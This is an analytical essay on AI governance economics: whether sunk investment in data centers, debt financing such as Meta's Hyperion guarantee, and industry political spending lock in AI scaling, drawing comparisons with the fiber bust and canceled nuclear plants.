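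Supporters can reply that a moratorium stops the commitments from growing. Some of the contracts Anthropic signed in 2026 cover sites that already existed, such as SpaceX's Colossus 1, but a moratorium at the start of the year could have blocked many of the others before anyone had spent money on them. A government that waits until the data centers exist faces much stronger resistance from their owners.

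A moratorium would also make a later cap more effective. If it slowed the growth of a lab's compute from fourfold to twofold a year, the formula above implies that a 15% cap would set back R&D compute by two years instead of one. Scarcer compute would also make it easier for labs to sell the capacity that the cap freed. Without a cap, however, each lab would have to choose between using its scarce compute for research and using it to serve paying customers. A lab that expected better models to win the market could favor research.

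### Chips that accumulate during a pause

Moving compute to serving existing models brings in revenue to pay for the chips, but it also keeps them available for research. If a pause ended suddenly, companies could immediately use them all to develop new models.

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 64 for capabilities R&D. A government then caps the R&D share at 15% for a year, during which the lab's total compute grows to 400 units. At the end of the year, the lab is using 60 units for R&D. When the cap ends, it can return to a 64% share and use 256 units.

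The lab would have reached 256 without the cap, so the cap has not added any compute. But R&D compute now rises more than fourfold in days instead of over a year, so society has less time to see what somewhat better models can do before much better ones arrive. Progress could even be faster than before the cap if researchers found better algorithms in the meantime. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) regards halting AI progress and then resuming it in a worse position as a blunder. He sees more promise in pacing, which would let governments adjust the speed as they became more or less comfortable with the risks.

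The danger is greater if someone secretly breaks an international agreement. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* considers a scheme in which countries would destroy the data centers of any party caught cheating. If inspectors needed several days to detect the violation, the intelligence explosion might already be over, or the cheater might have copied its new models and research to somewhere safe. Forethought also worries that a cheater with millions of AI systems as capable as human experts could use them to find weaknesses in the inspections.

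People who favor a pause can answer that the extra time is useful even if chips accumulate. In Larsen and Dean's example, R&D that adds little to capabilities, such as safety research, gets nearly three times its former share of compute, and its findings would still be available when the cap ended. A construction moratorium would limit how much compute accumulates. If the lab's total compute had stayed at 100 units, lifting the cap would have raised R&D compute from 15 units to 64, a quarter of what the lab could use for R&D after a year of building.

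A government could also lift the cap gradually. If it let the R&D share double every six months, the lab would need about a year to go from 15% back to 64%. This would also help the labs financially by giving them time to find other compute for the customers they signed up during the pause.

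## Who defends the assets, and who opposes them

Many people besides the AI companies earn money from the build-out, but they need different things from it, so how much political support the companies can count on depends on what a government tries to limit. For example, an electrician who wires data centers could lose the job under a ban on new sites, but would not lose income at first under a cap that moved compute from research to serving customers.

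### What each group would lose

| Group | Less construction | A cap on training compute | A change of method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Most of their growth in sales | Some orders, if serving cannot absorb the chips | A great deal, if the method needs other hardware |
| Cloud companies | Money spent on half-built sites, though finished ones could charge more | Little, if customers buy the freed capacity | The value of chips that cannot run it |
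| Utilities | The return on plants and lines they would have built | Almost nothing while the sites keep drawing power | Sales, if it needs much less electricity |
| Construction unions | Jobs, almost immediately | Nothing on current sites, perhaps some later ones | Little, unless AI needs fewer buildings |
| Landowners | The premium a developer pays over the price of farmland | Nothing once they have sold | Nothing once they have sold |
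| States and towns | Future tax revenue | Little | Some tax revenue, if sites shrink |

Utilities earn their regulated return regardless of what the data centers they supply are used for. Entergy's ten plants for Meta in Louisiana cost about $16.1 billion. At an allowed return of 7%, they would earn Entergy's shareholders and lenders about $1.1 billion in their first full year, even if Meta stopped training models there.

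Construction workers depend more on new projects than on finished ones. The developer of a data center for OpenAI and Oracle in Saline Township, Michigan, promised more than 2,500 union construction jobs, but Schneier and Sanders point out that finished data centers employ very few people. The same workers could build power plants or factories, but fewer of those are being ordered.

Local governments collect property tax for as long as a site operates. Some, including Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, also tax the computers inside. Chips lose taxable value as they age, so these governments gain revenue each time an owner replaces them, whether the new chips train models or run them.

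States often give up tax revenue to attract data centers. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites research that projects the cost of Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers at $3.3 billion. At the state's 6.25% rate, an owner saves about $1.7 million on the $26.8 million of chips for each megawatt of capacity, and saves again when it replaces them.

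Of the groups in the table, chip makers come closest to needing continued scaling, because they earn most of their money from new chips. But even Nvidia could prosper under a cap on training if customers wanted enough AI from existing models. Shareholders of the AI labs depend most directly on more capable models, because they have paid prices that assume much higher revenue.

### Public guarantees and subsidies

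In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, private investors and perhaps the government would help finance its chips. She mentioned a federal "backstop" for the loans. After an outcry, she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout the next day and said that if one leading American developer failed, others would take its place. Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers.

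Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. The company had also written to the White House in October, asking it to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, servers and grid equipment. So OpenAI did want public money for construction, though it disavowed the kind of support Friar had described.

A guarantee would help scaling more directly than most political favors. Lenders charge less interest on a guaranteed loan, which reduces the capital charge. If the capital charge in the earlier example fell from 8 to 7, a company would need expected revenue of 11 instead of 12 to build a new site.

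Power companies have obtained such help more easily. In October 2025 the Department of Energy guaranteed a $1.6 billion loan for AEP to rebuild transmission lines. In November, twelve days after Sacks ruled out a bailout, the department announced a $1 billion loan to Constellation for the Three Mile Island reactor whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy. A government can defend these loans more easily because other customers could use the lines and the reactor. Sacks's reply to OpenAI counts against AI Now's prediction that AI firms will become too big to fail, although an adviser can rule out a bailout far more easily before a failure than during one.

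### Federal action on permits and state laws

Trump signed an order in July 2025 to speed up federal permits for large data centers and the power equipment that serves them, and to make federal land available. Schneier and Sanders say the administration is willing to override states that object to AI infrastructure.

Overriding state laws about AI itself has proved harder. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to strip a provision against state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. He told them to spare state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms, so on paper, at least, he was trying to protect AI models from state law more than data centers.

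When the leading labs endorsed slower development in September 2026, Trump refused. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that his reason was that America must stay ahead of China. Trump may also have been thinking of share prices and construction jobs, but the argument he gave doesn't depend on data centers having already been built.

### What the industry's campaign money achieved

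A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invest about that much every hour. The companies have spent very little this way compared with what they might rationally pay to protect their assets.

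Most of the money went through two rival networks. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. These donors would all gain from the growth of AI companies, but none is a utility, builder or chip maker.

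The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave the network $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an affiliated nonprofit, on condition that the money not go to elections. Anthropic took on most of its roughly $900 billion of commitments in the same year, which suggests that large commitments do not reliably turn a company against regulation.

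Schneier and Sanders offer the less flattering explanation that heavier regulation suits a company that presents itself as the ethical, compliant choice. They may be right about the motive, but a lab with enormous fixed payments still judged that it could operate under stricter rules or would benefit from them.

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. In the June Democratic primary for a House seat, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

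After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge's analysis, published a week before the election, found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest amount spent on such a race was the $4.8 million that two groups linked to Leading the Future spent on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

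The industry's record looks even worse in some reports that combine it with cryptocurrency. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. But *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes about $170 million of the money to crypto, including the $64 million that failed to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, so those results are weak evidence about AI.

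The money may have bought influence despite the election losses. White describes crypto groups giving modest sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, to reward their loyalty. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats, and it may not learn until 2027 whether the winners feel they owe it anything.

### Votes against data centers

Voters decided 41 local measures on data centers in November 2026, and all but one went against the industry. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counts 21 of the 41 measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned all data centers.

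Several of the Ohio measures passed with more than 70% of the vote, according to Ruddock. Build American AI, an affiliate of Leading the Future, had spent at least $2.54 million on television in the state, but the measures still passed. Brown, who won Ohio's Senate seat, had called his opponent "the face of data centers". Voters had many other reasons to choose him, so the local measures are better evidence of what people think about data centers. A poll in October found that 71% of Ohioans wanted a temporary ban on new construction.

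Trapnell says voters worry about water, electricity, land, noise and strain on the grid. None of these worries is about how capable AI becomes, and a data center that only served old models would raise all of them. But in an October poll quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Schneier and Sanders suggest that opposing a data center may feel like the only tangible way to act on that concern. Training runs don't need zoning permits, so people who want to slow AI have few other ways to vote against it.

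Some opposition has reached state government. Ruddock reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for pauses on construction. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, urged her predecessor to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Democrats won control of Georgia's utility commission for the first time since 1996. Electricity bills had become a central issue in the commission's elections the year before, and commissioners who campaigned against high bills may be less favorable to utilities.

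Even a large investment doesn't guarantee a politician's support. Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro had boasted of Amazon's plan to spend $20 billion on AI infrastructure in the state. In August 2026, while facing an opponent who wanted to halt data centers, he imposed strict new requirements on their developers, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on approving data centers of 20 megawatts or more, to last until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, and it did not become law. The Jay project had not yet been built. Mills was protecting jobs and taxes that the town hoped to gain, and sunk investment in AI had little to do with her veto.

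It is uncertain how much construction the opposition will prevent. MacCarthy and Klaus cite one estimate that 41% of planned data center capacity is in states that back a pause, and another that stricter local scrutiny could affect half of proposed AI capacity. But developers who lose one site can often find another. In *Data Centers’ Political Battle*, a Morgan Stanley podcast recorded in July, Salvatore (2026) expected strong AI investment despite the pushback, and thought supply constraints might even accelerate that investment.

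MacCarthy and Klaus also quote the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who thinks the backlash against AI companies "might save them from themselves" by preventing a glut. They add that when new capacity is scarce, a company has less reason to fear that a rival's spending will produce a much better model. But local bans would calm the race only if they affected rivals about equally, which may not happen if one company has sites in Texas and another has sites in Ohio.

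### How Saline Township lost

In September 2025, Saline Township, a farming community of about 3,000 people, refused to rezone land for the OpenAI and Oracle data center. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners who wanted to sell then sued, arguing that the township was illegally excluding a legitimate use of land. The township settled within weeks. It let the project go ahead, and the developer agreed to pay about $14 million for local fire services, farmland preservation and community projects. In December the state regulator approved contracts for the utility DTE to supply the site with 1.4 gigawatts.

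The township could have kept fighting, but a long case would have been expensive for such a small community, and if it lost, it might have ended up with the data center but no concessions. Landowners were useful allies to the developer because they could object, as local residents, to restrictions on their own property.

Schneier and Sanders conclude from cases like this that opposition works best against speculative, early-stage proposals, and that well-funded projects can overcome it. If they are right, a count of blocked projects exaggerates the effect on AI, since many of them might never have opened anyway. Developers could also challenge the bans that voters passed in November. But Related Digital had not yet built anything in Saline when it sued. It was fighting for expected profit, with money and legal rights that a warehouse developer could also have used.

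### Leicht on the politics of pacing

Leicht distinguishes three types of pacing and argues that their politics differ. Input limits restrict the resources, such as compute, used to make AI more capable. Safety gates require developers to meet a standard before they continue. Speed limits cap the amount of progress in a given period. He thinks a lasting policy would use all three in sequence.

Leicht argues that input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on. Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move compute from R&D to serving, and Sacks has similarly argued for spending more compute on products. Leicht notes that a cynic might attribute Zuckerberg's support to Meta being better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. He also warns that companies could game such limits fairly easily.

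A construction moratorium and a cap on R&D compute are both input limits, but they divide people differently. Neighbors and many ratepayers support a moratorium, while unions, utilities and chip makers have the most to lose from it. A cap does little for someone who lives beside a noisy cooling system, and it threatens the builders only if it eventually reduces orders. Supporters of a cap can't assume the people who voted against data centers will join them, but they also face fewer natural opponents.

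Safety gates and speed limits affect asset owners even less directly, and the labs bear most of the cost. Parekh notes that when Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay and 14-day speed limit on 30 November, the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading. One morning's price is weak evidence, but shareholders apparently did not panic over a short delay. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that, within days of filing confidentially to go public in June, Anthropic had suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if other developers agreed and someone could enforce it.

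Leicht thinks technology optimists have their own reason to support pacing. If AI moves too fast, frightened politicians might shut down a lab, ban new models or order companies to use all their compute for customers. A milder policy now might prevent that. He also expects Congress and the White House to become willing to limit AI without a deal with China, though Trump had refused to do so two months earlier.

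### How far the protection extends

Governments have given permits, tax exemptions and loans to builders of data centers and power plants. Most of that help would be just as useful for serving existing models, so the record does not fully support the claim that these assets protect scaling. The clearest efforts to protect the development of more capable models came from investors in AI companies and from a president worried about China.

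No legislature has voted on a binding cap on training compute, so the alliance behind the build-out has not faced its hardest test. A utility might oppose a cap even if it lost nothing in the first year, because it feared losing the next data center campus as a customer. Chip makers would have more reason to oppose one, and they could tell unions and governors that construction jobs were at risk. Whether anyone believed them would depend on how busy the existing data centers stayed running trained models for users.

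Local politics may also change once a data center opens. Before construction, the neighbors can vote against it, and the town would lose only an offer. Afterwards, the landowners have sold and the builders have left, but the town relies on the taxes. None of the November measures that Trapnell describes would close an operating data center. Local politics, like the costs, therefore makes new sites harder to start and gives towns reasons to keep old ones open. Scaling needs new sites every year, so for now local politics hinders it more than it helps.

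## Whether the risk of stranded assets weakens the lock-in or deepens it

Some opponents of data centers fear that the AI companies will fail and leave the buildings behind. In August 2026, the newsletter Interconnected quoted one of them, Sarah Babbs, an activist in Saline, Michigan, who thinks AI may be a bubble and worries that the sites could end up like abandoned factories. Many lenders and shareholders also worry about a bubble, which makes them less willing to pay for new sites. But anyone who would lose money if an existing site closed has a reason to fight whatever might close it.

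### Before and after the money is spent

In the earlier example, a firm builds a data center if it expects revenue above 12 a year, of which 8 repays the capital and 4 covers running costs. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a rule, a new technology or weak demand will leave the site earning only 4 a year for its whole life. The firm then builds only if revenue *R* in the good case satisfies

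0.8*R* + 0.2 × 4 > 12,

so *R* has to exceed 14 instead of 12.

After construction, the same risk gives the owner a reason to resist change. If a proposed rule would cut the site's annual earnings from 12 to 4, the owner stands to lose 8 a year. The owner might also have to take a write-down, which lowers the asset's recorded value to reflect its reduced worth. A write-down uses no cash, but it lowers reported profit, can breach the terms of a loan and embarrasses the executives who approved the project.

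Both effects change if somebody else bears the loss. Suppose a guarantor promises to make up any revenue below 12. The firm no longer needs 14 in the good case, and it has no reason to fight the rule. The guarantor now has a reason to fight it, and can fight hard if it is a large company with lobbyists. If households bear the loss instead, each paying a little more for electricity, they have less influence over the rule, and they had little say in whether the firm built the site.

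A government that expects to limit AI could discourage construction by saying so early. But if companies expect existing sites to be exempt, an early warning gives them a reason to build before the limits take effect.

### From company cash to borrowed money

Until 2025 the largest technology companies paid for data centers mainly with cash from their other businesses. Interconnected finds that Meta, Google, Amazon and Oracle issued hardly any bonds three years ago, but issued more than $100 billion worth in 2025 and almost $200 billion worth in 2026 by August. Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers worldwide to issue $250 billion in 2026 and $420 billion in 2027, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026).

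Investors who buy ordinary Amazon bonds can expect Amazon to repay them from its online shopping revenue even if AI disappoints. More of the new borrowing depends on particular AI projects. Some of it is private credit, or loans from investment funds instead of banks. Much of it goes through special-purpose companies that each own one project and borrow in their own name. If a project fails, the lenders can seize it, but they have no claim on the technology company that was using it unless that company guaranteed the debt.

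These lenders look closely at the tenant's lease. The law firm Clifford Chance, which worked on the Hyperion financing, explains in *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) that rating a data center bond essentially means rating the lease. Rating agencies will not accept a tenant's right to leave whenever it likes, and they give little or no credit for optional renewals. Initial terms of 15 years are common. The firm advises that any right to leave early carry a fee large enough to cover the outstanding debt.

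Fear of stranded assets can make contracts longer as well as shorter. A tenant that doubts future demand wants a short lease, while a lender with the same doubt wants a long one. If they can't agree, nobody builds the site. If the lender gets the long lease, the tenant is committed for longer than if nobody had worried about demand.

Oracle recently tested such a contract when power for a project in New Mexico was delayed. It notified the developer that events beyond its control excused or postponed its obligations. According to people familiar with the loan, cited in 华尔街见闻's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, Oracle would have to pay rent even if the power never arrived. One banker expected the dispute to make some lenders ask for stricter terms.

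Other lenders have accepted shorter contracts. CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion in August to buy chips, with a five-year loan backed by three-year customer contracts (Global Data Center Hub, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*, 2026). For the last two years of the loan, the lenders may depend on CoreWeave finding new customers for aging chips.

### Who loses if Meta leaves Hyperion

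Meta obtained both a short lease and long-term financing for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana. In October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80% of a joint venture that owns the campus, and Meta kept 20%. Meta (2025) put the cost of the buildings and their power, cooling and network connections at about $27 billion, which excludes the chips. A special-purpose company called Beignet sold $27.3 billion of bonds to pay for the project, and BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them, according to Fortune (2025).

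Meta will rent the campus from 2029 on four-year leases, which it can renew for up to 20 years in total. The first four years cost $12.31 billion. In return for the right to leave, Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves within the first 16 years and the campus is then worth less than an agreed amount, it pays the difference, subject to certain conditions. The agreed amount starts at about $28 billion and declines over time. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that the guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders.

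The table shows who would lose if Meta left in 2033, the earliest date its leases allow, and few other companies wanted the campus.

| Party | Role | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Tenant, guarantor and 20% owner | The guarantee payment, much of its stake, and the cost of moving its chips |
| Blue Owl's funds | 80% owner | Whatever the sale and the guarantee don't cover, up to their whole investment |
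| Bondholders | Lenders of $27.3 billion | Any shortfall that is left after Blue Owl's funds have lost everything |
| Entergy's other customers | None | Possibly part of the cost of the power plants |

That order of payment comes from Miller (2026), in *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC*, a filing for two groups that want Louisiana's regulator to examine the deal. Miller writes that Meta would cover the whole shortfall, but Meta says its payment is capped. MBI Deep Dives' *The coming debt deluge?* estimates the cap at $22.95 billion, with investors bearing any loss beyond it. In its first-quarter 2026 report, Meta put its maximum loss at $45.99 billion, including rent, its stake, construction money it still owes and the full guarantee.

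The guarantee makes Meta less likely to leave. Suppose that by 2033 the agreed amount has fallen to $24 billion and the campus would sell for $14 billion. Leaving costs Meta $10 billion, while staying four more years costs about $12.3 billion if the rent doesn't change. Meta therefore stays unless the campus is worth less than $2.3 billion to it over those four years. Without the guarantee, it would leave if the campus were worth less than $12.3 billion. (The example ignores the smaller guarantee that would still apply in 2037.)

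If another company would pay $24 billion for the campus, Meta could leave without paying anything. In an industry-wide slowdown, when nobody else wanted the campus, the guarantee would bind Meta much as a take-or-pay contract does. A policy that made data centers less valuable to other companies would also cost Meta money, even if Meta no longer needed this campus.

Meta pays for the right to leave through its rent, which has to cover the interest on Beignet's bonds. In *Study*, findvalue23 compares the 6.58% interest on those bonds with 5.44% on Meta's own long-term debt. On $27.3 billion, the difference is about $310 million a year.

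The venture's debt does not appear on Meta's balance sheet, because Meta judges that it doesn't control the decisions that matter most to the venture, such as finding new tenants. The auditor EY accepted this judgment but flagged it as a critical audit matter, according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026). Moody's has warned that short leases with guarantees can understate what hyperscalers effectively owe, Capacity reports. Shareholders who underestimate a commitment are less likely to object before the company signs it.

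### How investors behaved in late 2026

Investors turned against the weakest borrowers first. Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that bonds issued by CoreWeave, which owes about $50 billion, fell in mid-October until some yielded 15–16%. Insuring its debt against default cost about 12% of the insured amount per year. Later that month, the cost of insuring the debt of Oracle, SpaceX and Broadcom also jumped, although 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026) notes that technology giants raised tens of billions of dollars in the same week.

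On 5 November, companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion in market value. According to Reuters, some banks that had competed for AI deals a few weeks earlier became reluctant to lend, even with a guarantee from a company such as Google. Chip makers' shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

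Several borrowers changed their plans. Nebius, which rents out compute, dropped a proposed high-yield bond (one from a borrower with a weak credit rating) and took a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup instead. The data center operator QTS cut a debt sale from about $800 million to $300 million to avoid paying the higher interest that investors asked for, according to Ad Valorem's *QTS Cuts Its AI Debt Sale By About 60%* (2026), an AI-written market note. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* reports that CleanSpark, which is developing a data center for Meta, had to offer large concessions. The company sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar with 7.875% interest.

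Higher interest rates raise the cost of buildings more than the cost of chips, because owners repay loans for buildings over a longer period. If a company's interest rate rises from 8% to 15%, roughly the gap between CleanSpark's new bonds and CoreWeave's old ones, its equal yearly payments rise 19% for chips financed over five years and 57% for a building financed over 20. Expensive credit would therefore slow new sites more than it would slow the replacement of chips in old ones.

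By early December, some of the money had returned. On December 7, two data center developers, TeraWulf and Applied Digital, offered $6.7 billion of high-yield bonds, the first such AI deals in two months, according to Ad Valorem's *The AI Debt Squeeze* (2026). TeraWulf is building a campus for Anthropic, and Google will guarantee the rent until Anthropic has had a strong credit rating for three months. The same day, CoreWeave announced that the trading firm Jane Street would buy another $3 billion of its shares, according to 中财网's *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压* (2026).

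Also on the 7th, Bloomberg's analysts cut their forecast of investment from 2027 to 2030 by specialist data center developers and neoclouds, the newer companies that rent out AI compute, from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion. They blamed expensive borrowing and delays with power and permits. 中华网's *AI基建烧钱潮踩刹车了吗 资本开支预测下调40%* (2026) emphasizes that expectations had changed but the companies had not made matching cuts. The reduction averages $129 billion a year, less than a tenth of what TrendForce expects the nine largest cloud companies to spend in 2027. Bloomberg's analysts also lowered their forecasts for Microsoft by 11% and Amazon by 2%.

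The market falls made borrowing harder for companies with weak credit, but none of the hyperscalers, which do most of the spending, appears to have lowered its plans because of them. Microsoft's $5 billion cut in October was due to late suppliers. A fund manager quoted by 华尔街见闻 said that getting capacity running quickly mattered more to many companies than the cost of borrowing.

Fear of stranded assets can also add to the losses. Interconnected points out that local bans delay revenue while interest keeps accumulating, so residents who want to avoid an abandoned data center could help bankrupt its owner. Interconnected's tracker showed 183 local moratoriums in August, up from 55 in April.

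### American fiber after 2000

In the late 1990s, American telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable. Internet traffic was roughly doubling each year, but many executives believed it was doubling every hundred days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. New equipment also let each strand carry far more data, which added to the surplus. In 2002 the Wall Street Journal cited an estimate that only 2.7% of the installed fiber was in use.

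Bandwidth prices on busy routes such as New York to London fell by more than 90%. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 and listed $22.4 billion of assets. A Singapore company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. That price valued all of its shares at about $407 million, less than 2% of the listed assets. After an accounting fraud, WorldCom filed in July 2002 with $107 billion of assets, then the largest American bankruptcy, but both companies' networks kept carrying traffic.

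Shareholders lost everything and lenders lost a great deal, but the cables were as useful as before, and cheap capacity later helped streaming video and cloud computing grow. Wang and Chen make the same point about the dot-com companies, many of which were greatly overvalued even though the internet became central to the economy. If someone buys the data center in the earlier example for a tenth of its construction cost, the capital charge is 0.8 instead of 8, and the buyer earns its required return at any revenue above 4.8. At a revenue of 7, which could bankrupt the first owner, the new owner exceeds that return and can undercut anyone who paid full price.

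The crash stopped most telecom companies from laying new long-distance cable for a while, because they could rent existing cable so cheaply, but the technology remained in use.

### Canceled nuclear plants

American utilities ordered about 250 nuclear reactors and canceled nearly half of them. The best-known failure was the Washington Public Power Supply System, an agency of public utilities in Washington State. In the 1970s it set out to build five reactors for an estimated $4 billion. By 1981 the estimate had risen to about $24 billion, and demand for electricity was growing much more slowly than the utilities had forecast.

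The agency canceled plants 4 and 5 in January 1982. Eighty-eight utilities had promised to pay for them whether or not they ever produced power. In June 1983, Washington's supreme court ruled that the state's public utilities had never had the authority to make that promise. The agency defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds the next month, the largest municipal default in the country up to then. Bondholders later recovered about $750 million in a settlement, a third of what they had lent.

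The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells electricity, had backed the bonds for the other three plants. Only plant 2 opened, but Bonneville's customers also paid for plants 1 and 3. Whether investors or households bore the loss depended on which plant's bonds the investors had bought.

Plant 3 was about three-quarters complete when work stopped in 1983. By the earlier rule, a firm that has already spent three-quarters of the capital finishes the project if expected revenue exceeds 2 + 4 = 6, half of what it would need to start. But the rule applies only if the firm can borrow the remaining quarter. After the default, nobody would lend to the agency, so it could not finish the plant even though its sunk costs gave it a reason to.

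In a more recent case, the South Carolina utility SCE&G abandoned two half-built reactors in July 2017. Miller recounts that regulators found the utility had withheld information, and they barred it from recovering $1.962 billion from customers. Customers still had to pay for some of the earlier spending.

Canceled reactors were worth far less than unused fiber, because a partly built reactor generates no electricity and costs billions to finish. Completed reactors supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity for decades, although utilities ordered no new ones for about 30 years after 1978. As with fiber, financial losses stopped the expansion, but the finished assets stayed in use.

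### Where AI differs

Unused chips lose value faster than unused fiber. A four-year glut would use up 16% of the life of a cable that lasts 25 years and 80% of the life of a chip that lasts five. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has said that the company can earn money from a finished data center for more than 30 years without paying the start-up cost again. That may be true of the building, but Amazon would have to replace the chips about five times over that time.

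A crash would therefore make compute cheap for only a few years, unlike the wave of fiber bankruptcies, which made capacity cheap for decades. Suppose revenue stays at 7 and a buyer gets the bankrupt data center for almost nothing. The buyer runs the chips until they wear out but doesn't replace them, because new chips are worth buying only if revenue exceeds 10, even when the building is free. It then closes the site or leases it to someone else.

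During those few years, however, a crash could speed up AI development. A cash-rich developer could buy or rent chips at a fraction of their original cost and use them for training. A government that wanted a pause could not rely on a financial collapse to cause one, and it might most need to limit capabilities R&D just after the collapse.

Owners also differ in how much they can afford to lose. Most of the fiber companies that failed had no other large business. The neoclouds resemble them, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon have profits from elsewhere and could buy the assets of bankrupt companies. Companies were using almost none of the fiber in 2002, whereas older AI chips still rented for good prices in late 2026, so a glut had not yet arrived, though one may still come.

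### When the risk limits lock-in

The risk of stranded assets limits lock-in when whoever would bear the loss can still refuse to spend the money. In late 2026 this applied most to neoclouds, because they needed new loans to grow and their lenders could turn them down. When a hyperscaler adds a guarantee, lenders have less reason to refuse, and a company with far more political influence would bear the loss. The site then gets built, and the guarantor has a reason to defend the value of data centers for years.

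Government support could weaken the restraint further. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *Maybe there is no AI bubble*, suspects that governments would rescue data centers after a crash because AI is useful for surveillance, and compares this to how European states built highways and encouraged driving despite public hostility to cars. The motive is speculative, and in 2025 the White House ruled out a federal bailout. But even without a promised rescue, investors who expected one would lend more freely today, and taxpayers would share the risk without having agreed to it.

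The short life of chips weakens the lock-in. Chips are the largest expense, and companies have to decide every few years whether to buy new ones, so lenders and shareholders get repeated chances to refuse funding. Those chances matter less when a lab has ordered chips years ahead or a guarantor has promised to cover the loss. Stranding risk would limit lock-in more if companies disclosed their guarantees before signing them, and if governments said early which limits on AI they might impose and that existing sites would not be exempt.
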